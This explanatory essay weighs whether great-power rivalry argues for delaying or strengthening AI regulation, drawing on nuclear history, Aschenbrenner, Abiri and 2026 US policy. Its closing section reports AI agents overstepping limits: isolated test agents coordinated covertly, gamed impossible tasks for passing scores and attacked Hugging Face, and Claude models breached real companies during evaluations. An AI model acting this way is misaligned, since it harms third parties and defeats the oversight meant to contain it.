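# Great-power rivalry and AI regulation: the arguments from the Manhattan Project and nuclear arms control

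## What the dispute is about

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and the United States counts both China and Russia as military rivals. Governments are deciding what AI companies may do and what they must disclose. The dispute is about whether competition with China and Russia is a reason for a government to delay rules on AI or to hasten them.

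Both answers have supporters in Washington. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that under a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China," while House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted "decisive congressional action immediately," NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported. President Trump objects more broadly than Johnson, and has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he regards as critical for global competition, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

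The word "regulation" covers at least three activities, and rivalry bears on each of them differently. These politicians are not all talking about the same one. Johnson objected to a moratorium, but someone can do that and still want companies to report accidents.

### Rules at home, understandings and binding limits

Domestic rules are laws that a country imposes on its own developers, whatever its rivals do. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July 2026. It would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a fight over the bill that is largely about who gets to legislate on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The original text barred the states from adding obligations in those areas, but a revision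 that one of the sponsors outlined in November would let stricter state laws stand. Some of the opposition to such laws has little to do with China. The trade group CCIA argues mainly from cost, claiming that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external auditors, as domestic regulation might. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

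An understanding between rivals is a statement by two governments about how they will behave, without inspections or penalties for withdrawing. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) recommends that pledge as a precedent for AI. After the Shenzhen talks of November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a similar understanding on military AI, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use it. He also said that American labs needed to maintain their technological lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Rivals can therefore reach this kind of understanding while still competing all-out.

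Binding international limits are obligations, normally in a treaty, that cap what states may build or do. The usual model is nuclear arms control. Under New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian nuclear forces, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers. Comparable limits on AI between the United States and China exist only as proposals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys proposals ranging from an international agency to a worldwide moratorium on frontier development.

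The claim that regulation would hand the lead to China is strongest against rules at home, because those could slow American companies while leaving Chinese ones alone. It is much weaker against a treaty that slows both countries, where the worry is cheating. An informal understanding would demand little of either country, and the natural objection is that it may not accomplish much. Someone who says "we can't regulate because of China" should therefore say which of the three they mean.

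### The terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary a little, and Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as the standard. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In September 2026, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent was using this broad sense in November when he spoke of military decisions "that SI makes." A reader who took him to mean machines far cleverer than any human would think the two presidents had made a much stranger agreement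 than they did.

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips, and the FRONTIER Act uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute matters to this dispute because it is physical. Klyman and Piliero point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, that a frontier model needs advanced chips, and that few actors have large quantities of either. Most proposals to limit AI start from this similarity.

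A *lead* is the time a rival needs to match the leader's present capability. If the rival would need six months to build what the leader has today, the lead is six months, whatever the leader builds in the meantime. A *decisive advantage* is a superiority large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. The two are easy to confuse. Those who fear that a modest lead could become decisive often appeal to an "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on at increasing speed. If that happened, AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The question is unsettled, and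 it matters because a country can survive coming second if no lead can become decisive.

A *security dilemma* is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make its rivals less safe and provoke them to respond. Something similar happens when a family buys a heavy SUV for protection in a collision. Neighbors with small cars are now less safe, because the SUV does more damage to whatever it hits, so some of them buy SUVs too. The buyers have all spent more money, and the first family has lost part of the protection it paid for, even though nobody meant any harm. The problem is worse between states because each government also has to guess whether the other is arming out of fear or ambition.

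A *race* is competition in which each side speeds up because it believes the other is doing so. That belief can be false at first and become true because people act on it. An arms race is a race in weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy, but accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI. Klyman and Piliero, however, list arms races among the things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common.

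*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. A capable system with badly chosen goals could do great harm without malice, as a by-product of pursuing those goals. Frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, as AP notes. In a full loss of control, nobody could stop such behavior or prevent it from happening again.

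*Agreed limits* are restrictions on AI development that two or more states accept together, and *verification* is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is an example of serious verification. The two countries sent inspectors to each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases and, over the treaty's 15 years, exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026). Verification can also fail while a treaty remains in force. Russia suspended its part in the inspections after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the treaty lasted until February 2026.

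Last, *mutual vulnerability* means that each side can do unacceptable damage to the other, no matter what the other does first. The United States and the Soviet Union reached it once each had enough nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be used to strike back. One of the harder questions in the dispute is whether anything like it could exist for AI.

### China and Russia are different rivals

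Speeches about "our adversaries" tend to put China and Russia together. For AI policy they present different problems.

Rendall and colleagues name China and the United States as the two countries at the forefront of AI development, and Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the two controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the compute needed to build AI models. American politicians who warn that regulation will let a rival overtake the United States mean China, however large the American lead is now.

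Russia matters chiefly for its nuclear arsenal and its war in Ukraine. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 warheads each and China's at more than 600. Moscow has also threatened to use nuclear weapons during the war in Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). A country can be dangerous in an AI race without having frontier AI. If Russian leaders believed that American AI could one day locate their submarines, they might prepare their forces to launch more quickly. They might also hand some launch decisions to machines, which Rendall and colleagues think could tempt weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union already built a system for automating launch decisions, known as the "dead hand."

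This difference complicates arguments from history. Washington did most of its nuclear bargaining with Moscow, but on AI it would have to bargain with Beijing, which has consistently rejected three-way talks on nuclear reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Decades of American and Russian inspections are good evidence that bitter rivals can verify a deal, but weaker evidence that China would agree to one.

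### The nuclear events

Both sides use nuclear history anyway. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, while advocates of agreed limits look to the treaties that came later. These are the events that matter most to the argument:

- 1942–46, Manhattan Project: the United States builds the first atomic bombs and drops two on Japan.
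- 1946, Baruch Plan: Washington proposes international control of atomic energy, and Moscow rejects the plan.
- 1949, first Soviet test: the American monopoly ends.
- 1963, hotline and Partial Test Ban: the superpowers set up a direct link and give up all but underground tests.
- 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty: states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them.
- 1972, SALT I and the ABM Treaty: the superpowers cap missile launchers and restrict missile defenses.
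- 1987, INF Treaty: the superpowers agree to scrap their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range.
- 2010, New START: Washington and Moscow cap deployed strategic warheads; the treaty expires in February 2026.

The first limit on this list that both superpowers accepted came fourteen years after the first Soviet test. Advocates of agreed limits on AI generally hope for a faster agreement, and those who expect AGI soon need one.

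Writers also disagree about how far the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. A nuclear power plant can run without the steps that make bomb material, but the same AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Governments built the bomb, whereas in 2023 private companies produced 51 notable machine learning models and governments produced two. A developer who releases a model openly can also do very little to stop it from spreading.

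Hatz grants most of this but still defends the comparison. She argues that nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and stability, and that its failures are instructive even where its successes don't apply to AI. That seems right, provided anyone making the comparison says which part of the history they think applies. The Cold War can teach a fair amount about how suspicious governments bargain, but much less about how to inspect software.

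### The four positions

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a rival might overtake the United States, the competition might set off a war, and humans might lose control of the technology. People who rank these dangers differently tend to reach different conclusions about regulation, even when they agree on most of the facts.

Those who want to hold back regulation believe that rules slow American developers and that falling behind China would be worse than most of the harms the rules might prevent. Those who want stronger rules at home believe that rivalry pushes companies to cut corners, which is a reason to regulate sooner. Advocates of agreed limits believe that no country can make a race safe by acting alone, so the United States and China should restrict dangerous development together. Advocates of deterrence doubt that treaties will arrive in time or hold.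 They expect rivals to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to a decisive advantage.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Rendall and colleagues want the United States both to improve safety on its own and to cooperate with China. The best-known deterrence proposal, from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also includes measures to make the United States more competitive in AI and to keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors.

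## The case for holding regulation back while rivals compete

Politicians usually make this case in a sentence: China is racing, rules slow American companies down, so the rules should wait. That leaves out why second place would be so bad, and what the winner would do about the dangers of the technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied most of the missing steps in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. With some help from others on the same side, the strongest version goes like this:

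- The first country to build superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage over all the others.
- China will keep going whatever the United States does, and a treaty wouldn't stop it.
- Rules slow down the country that adopts them.
- A democracy with a comfortable lead can later spend part of it on safety and set the terms for everyone else.

If this is right, a rule that makes American AI a little safer today could leave the world less safe, because it uses up time the United States will need later. Someone who is very afraid of losing control of AI could accept every step of this argument, and Aschenbrenner himself shares that worry.

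### The premises

Aschenbrenner's main illustration of a decisive advantage is the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), one of the essays in the series, he recalls that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and that an American-led coalition with roughly equal numbers destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, in which case a lead of two or three years would be comparable to the coalition's. If AI improves itself fast enough, he thinks a lead of months might be enough.

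Iraq had no nuclear weapons and China has hundreds, so the comparison works only if the leading country could also disarm a nuclear rival. Aschenbrenner thinks it probably could, because better sensors would find the submarines, tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These are guesses about machines that nobody has built, and he concedes that we don't know the limits of science or what might slow progress. A reader who shares James Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power can reject the argument at this point.

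Aschenbrenner fears losing the race to superintelligence in large part because the Chinese Communist Party could win it. A dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that never disobey, and so end the coups and uprisings that have brought down other dictators. He says he doesn't know what the party intends, but he doesn't want anyone's freedom to depend on its restraint.

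In 2024 Aschenbrenner granted that China was behind, but forecast that once Beijing took AGI seriously, it would outbuild the United States and steal whatever it couldn't invent. Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He estimated that Chinese-made AI chips were only two or three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent. He also considered security at American labs so poor that infiltrating them was trivial.

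He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead on AGI is decisive, a country that broke the treaty with a secret crash program could win the whole contest.

Members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argued from prudence instead. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI program, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had fallen behind. That rule is a reasonable way to prepare for surprises, but no evidence about China could ever overturn it, and if officials in Beijing apply it to America, the two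 countries will race even if neither wanted to. Aschenbrenner's wording is more careful but also more awkward for his own side, because he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Party woke up to AGI, and a highly publicized American crash program is one of the things that might cause that.

Vice President JD Vance made the most prominent case that rules slow the country that adopts them at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to Associated Press' *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (2025). The Washington Times (February 2025) reported that he said the future of AI "will be won by building" and mentioned power plants and chip factories. But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him as denying that all concerns about safety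 "go out the window."

OpenAI made the link to China explicit a month later, in its advice to the White House on a forthcoming AI plan. According to The Washington Times (March 2025), the company asked for a federal approach that would cancel out any benefit China gets when American companies have to comply with burdensome state laws. OpenAI proposed replacing those laws with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The argument is plausible, since California can regulate a lab in San Francisco much more easily than one in Hangzhou. But OpenAI would save money under its proposal whether or not China lost anything, so its claims about how much the laws cost warrant some skepticism.

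Surprisingly little of this case concerns AI rules. Aschenbrenner's concrete example of how regulation could make the United States lose the race is environmental review and permitting, which he says can delay American power projects for a decade. A law on testing AI models wouldn't delay those projects.

Winning also matters for safety in this argument, because the leading country could use its lead to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines that it might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or to move much of its compute to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind its rival. Once it's clear that the United States will win, he would offer China and other adversaries a deal in which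 they accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States leaves their internal affairs alone and shares the peaceful benefits.

The idea is attractive, but it conflicts with the rest of the argument. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, a president with a six-month lead will be strongly tempted to use it to win outright. The idea also depends on the losing side staying calm as it loses, yet Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first.

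Several American companies share the country's lead over China. If OpenAI stopped for six months to check its work, its American competitors could overtake it long before a Chinese lab did, so no company can safely use the national lead to slow down by itself. Somebody has to be able to make them all slow down together, and the obvious candidate is a government with legal authority over AI companies. The argument for holding regulation back therefore seems to need something quite like regulation at the most important moment.

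### Few rules, or a state-run project

Aschenbrenner sees this problem, and he doesn't conclude that the government should leave AI companies alone. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, he calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a startup develop superintelligence. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would join a national effort, perhaps through defense contracts like Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, with less freedom to quit. Congress would fund the project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm its leaders. Private companies could go back to developing civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed.

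He also rejects licensing and safety standards but, unlike Vance, he thinks they are too weak. Regulation might suit slow AI development, he argues, but in an intelligence explosion officials would face life-or-death choices every week based on ambiguous data. He isn't confident that a government project would cope either, but he trusts it more than a handful of competing startups.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) belongs to the same camp and starts from espionage. It claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States, which outsiders can't easily check. If the claim is even partly true, it undermines the case for speed, because an American company that races ahead with poor security also speeds up China's progress.

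The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal falls somewhere between the two camps. Its *2024 Report to Congress* lists a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among ten key recommendations and specifies two actions. Congress should let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon should give AI supplies a "DX rating," the top priority in its purchasing system, so that suppliers fill those orders first. These actions would speed up the work without making labs more secure or models safer. All 12 members voted for the report, but it contains 32 recommendations, so the vote is limited evidence of how strongly they supported any one of them.

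When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, and that there were risks to confront along the way. Most Americans would share that preference, but it doesn't answer whether either government could control AGI. His colleague Randall Schriver didn't think the administration was "completely allergic" to regulation, and worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

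All of these people also assume that AGI is close. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *Lawfare* that the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's 2027 date for AGI need much more scrutiny. This objection matters more for a crash program than for ordinary deregulation, because a government that expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to confine researchers to a secure facility now.

### How the argument became policy

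The Trump administration adopted the argument for few rules but mostly did not pursue the state-run project. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and made American AI dominance official policy. His replacement order called for an AI Action Plan, intended partly to spare companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements," according to NITRD, the federal office that helped collect public comments on the plan.

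*Winning the Race*, the plan the White House published in July 2025, advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send AI-related funding, which gave states a reason to regulate lightly. Although the plan was the administration's main statement of the case for speed, it also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Trump couldn't repeal state laws by executive order, so the order he signed in December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

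The nearest thing to the Commission's program was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which overstates them a little. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. It doesn't put frontier AI development under state control or state AGI as its goal.

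The case for holding regulation back had become harder to make by September 2026. AI models had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that some guardrails were possible but named none, and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that China alone was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against the technology, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

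Trump's reasoning differs from Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead so that it can be careful. Trump told a technology conference in September that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax," as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* recounts. Somebody who believes that has no reason to seek a lead for the sake of safety, and would want one only to win.

Trump sounded more flexible in November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, so long as regulation didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). In the same interview he wrongly claimed that China has no guardrails. It has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, although much of what they control is content. Ten days after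 the broadcast, he was in Shenzhen opposing "globalist regulation" of AI in any form (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). This is compatible with what he told CBS, because he was now talking about rules from abroad rather than domestic ones.

### What Washington adopted all the same

The administration did create a process for reviewing models before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies run classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that protect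 critical infrastructure. Because 30 days is a maximum and the period ends with the release to partners, the order doesn't guarantee any particular length of review before a model reaches the public.

All of this is voluntary. The section on model review ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models.

The 30 days of access, which no company has to grant, were settled after a delay and a disagreement over the length. The White House invited top AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

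Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* called it "largely toothless." Both descriptions are fair, because the order gave the government a way to examine models early but no power to stop them.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses broadly. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The signers also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or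 regulations" as the technology develops, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditor and that companies share no common method of testing, so a company has a lot of say in how strict its own audit will be. In October Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

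The Accord weakens the claim that regulation would make the United States lose its lead, at least for rules of this kind. Six of the most important American AI companies accepted monitoring, audits and board oversight, and their leaders evidently didn't expect to lose to China as a result. If the companies keep their word, a law requiring the same steps would add little to their costs, and it would also hold to account any company that didn't. A defender of the Accord can reply that laws are slow to change and that fear of penalties makes companies over-cautious. Those are reasonable objections to a badly written law, but they have little to do with competition from China.

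### What each policy needs to be true

The argument for blocking state AI laws needs the fewest assumptions. It requires only that fifty sets of rules do more harm than good, and many people who have never thought about an intelligence explosion believe that. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence, a decisive advantage or even a hostile China, and it is compatible with one strong federal law.

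Refusing binding federal rules as well requires a much stronger argument. Each rule, even a light one such as accident reporting, would have to slow development, and the delay would have to matter more than whatever the rule would prevent. Even small delays would matter if the winner gained a decisive advantage, which is why Trump's version of the argument relies so heavily on the claim that "whoever wins AI wins". But if the stakes are that high, it's strange to leave security and testing to the goodwill of six companies.

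The case for a state-run project hardly depends on the claim that rules slow development, since such a project would restrict researchers more tightly than any AI bill in Congress. The case does assume that superintelligence is close and will be decisive, and that the government can run the project well. But Aschenbrenner, who recalls that officials paid little attention to atomic research until late 1941, expects the government to be late and clumsy again.

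The Commission asked for a crash program to reach AGI first, which makes sense only if nearly every part of the argument holds. AGI has to lead to a decisive advantage, China has to be set on getting there whatever America does, and the program mustn't provoke the Chinese effort it is meant to beat. Unless AGI turns out to be safe without special effort, somebody also has to slow the program down when it is ahead, against the wishes of people who have spent years and a great deal of money trying to speed it up. Neither of the two actions the Commission specified makes anyone responsible for doing that.

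## The case that rivalry calls for stronger rules at home

A careless AI company endangers its own country first, because its models run on that country's networks and people nearby may be the first to suffer if it loses control of a system. Supporters of stronger domestic rules conclude that the United States should regulate its AI developers whatever China does, much as it inspects its nuclear reactors regardless of how well Russia inspects its own.

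Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, makes the most direct version of this argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He accepts that AI is a national security problem and asks whether deregulation helps solve it. His title plays on "mutually assured destruction," the Cold War phrase for mutual vulnerability. He worries that the United States and China will each drop their safeguards out of fear of the other, leaving both exposed. He sees this happening mainly in Washington, but also in Beijing, which removed a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023.

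### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri's name for the view he opposes is the "Regulation Sacrifice." It holds that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety that oversight could buy in the near term, so governments should "win first and tidy up later." He says that this bet makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- *Durable Lead*: a burst of deregulated speed can produce a lasting gap that rivals can't quickly close.
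- *Low Drag*: rules such as licensing and mandatory testing slow developers enough to matter in the race. (The name is confusing, because the assumption is that rules cause a lot of drag.)
- *Net Security Benefit*: getting to the frontier first makes a country safer by more than hasty, lightly governed deployment makes it vulnerable.

Abiri argues that a lead in AI would not last. He cites a popular ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent to 1.7 percent in 13 months. He says AI spreads so fast because training gets cheaper every year, companies release models openly, hackers steal secrets, and researchers take their know-how to new jobs.

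Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. That is a large concession, since Aschenbrenner thinks a few months might be enough. Abiri also mentions the "potentially irreversible advantage" of deploying AGI weapons first, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that leads disappear. His evidence is good for the kind of AI that existed in early 2025, but it can't rule out an intelligence explosion.

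His evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. The median review of a new drug took 26.6 months before 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for reviews, and about 9.9 months after 2012. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox," a controlled setting for trying out new products, cut the time companies needed for authorization by 40 percent compared with the usual process.

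These cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. An AI lab facing its first testing law has no reviewer to wait for now, so even a quick review would add time. Abiri presents one survey as early data on AI regulation, but its questions for investors were about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies. The evidence better supports the modest claim that good rules needn't add much time than his bolder claim that they often speed companies up.

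### Three time horizons

Abiri focuses mostly on the assumption about security. He takes a timetable that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the Senate in July 2023 and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer in each period.

On a timescale of about one year, the main threats are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms decide what to show people, and legal liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. A Russian intelligence unit won't label its fakes, but platforms could treat unlabeled images with more suspicion. The big AI labs had already promised voluntarily to use labels, but Abiri describes the results as "sporadic to nonexistent," which is a bad sign for the voluntary accord of September 2026.

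Over one to three years, the worry is that AI could give a small group the expertise to make biological weapons, which once required a state laboratory. Abiri wants developers to test models for this risk before release and companies that make DNA to screen their orders. The case for the United States acting alone is fairly strong here, because a terrorist could use an American model against Americans whether or not China has a similar law. But the terrorist could also download an equally capable Chinese model if one were freely available. Abiri accepts that countries acting alone will probably fail to contain threats that cross borders so easily.

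Beyond three years comes AGI. (Counting from Amodei's testimony, that period began in July 2026.) Abiri thinks a badly aligned AGI with military powers might be impossible to recall or repair, so any effective rules would have to come first. He considers three reasons for hurrying anyway:

- Democracies should get there first, so that AGI reflects their values. Abiri replies that an authoritarian state could steal the system and modify it, in which case the winner's good intentions wouldn't count for much.
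- Safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Abiri replies that controls and research can coexist. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA under containment rules that grew stricter with the risk.
- A leader's technical gains compound, while its safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a country that slows down loses its position and gets little in return. Abiri replies that early rules have given countries lasting advantages, and points to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

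The answer about theft is the best of these, though it supports rules on lab security more clearly than other rules. The historical examples don't fit his case very well. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, so it provides little evidence of what a country gains by regulating alone. The biologists at Asilomar began with a voluntary moratorium, which is closer to what AI companies say they would prefer.

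### Which dangers a country can reduce alone

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of racing by studying war and diplomacy. They identify three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. They don't propose a detailed program of domestic rules, and such rules would affect each danger differently.

At most one country can win a race, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it might not be the United States. Most domestic rules don't reduce that risk, and rules that slow development a lot increase it. Rules on lab security are an exception. If rivals catch up mainly by stealing, a law that makes companies protect their models also protects the American lead.

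War could come from miscalculation. Governments can count missiles, but AI is much harder to measure, so two governments could enter a confrontation each believing that it would win. Secret hacking adds to this risk, because a country might not know that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Rendall and colleagues also expect an AI race to increase secrecy. Rules that require companies to publish what their models can do might therefore ease tensions a little, although a frightened rival could see the same publications as a reason to hurry.

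Domestic rules can help most with preventing loss of control. Unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, according to Rendall and colleagues, so a race rewards developers who neglect safety, and the least cautious one could decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

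Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19 percent. If American rules halve the American risk, the total falls to 14.5 percent, so Americans are safer even if China does nothing. But if Chinese developers see a chance to overtake and cut corners until their own risk reaches 15 percent, the total returns to about 19 percent. If American developers rushed instead, they could frighten Chinese developers into cutting corners, and both risks would rise. People who argue about domestic rules are therefore guessing how the rival will react, usually without saying so.

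Rendall and colleagues put more faith in research than in law. They suggest that a country that learns how to align AI should give the solution away, because no government wants its rivals to lose control of AI either. Rivals could use the solution even though a California statute wouldn't bind them. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

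They also raise an objection to Aschenbrenner that doesn't depend on China. He fears a dictator with superintelligence, but an American monopoly could produce one at home. Winning the race wouldn't prevent that, whereas laws about who controls the technology might.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, two American companies disclosed within nine days of each other that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether fast development itself creates security problems.

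OpenAI's incident was by far the larger. It happened during a test of how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

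The agents attacked Hugging Face because its security stood in the way of a good test score. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and the agents had no apparent aim of harming Hugging Face for its own sake. People who worry about misaligned AI have long predicted larger versions of this.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and then gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments and that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for giving the models internet access. The three models involved behaved differently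 once they had evidence that their targets were real.

Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organizations didn't notice. The word "cage" is an exaggeration if a misconfigured test had given Claude a way out, but it is worrying that the victims didn't notice and might never have found out without Anthropic's review.

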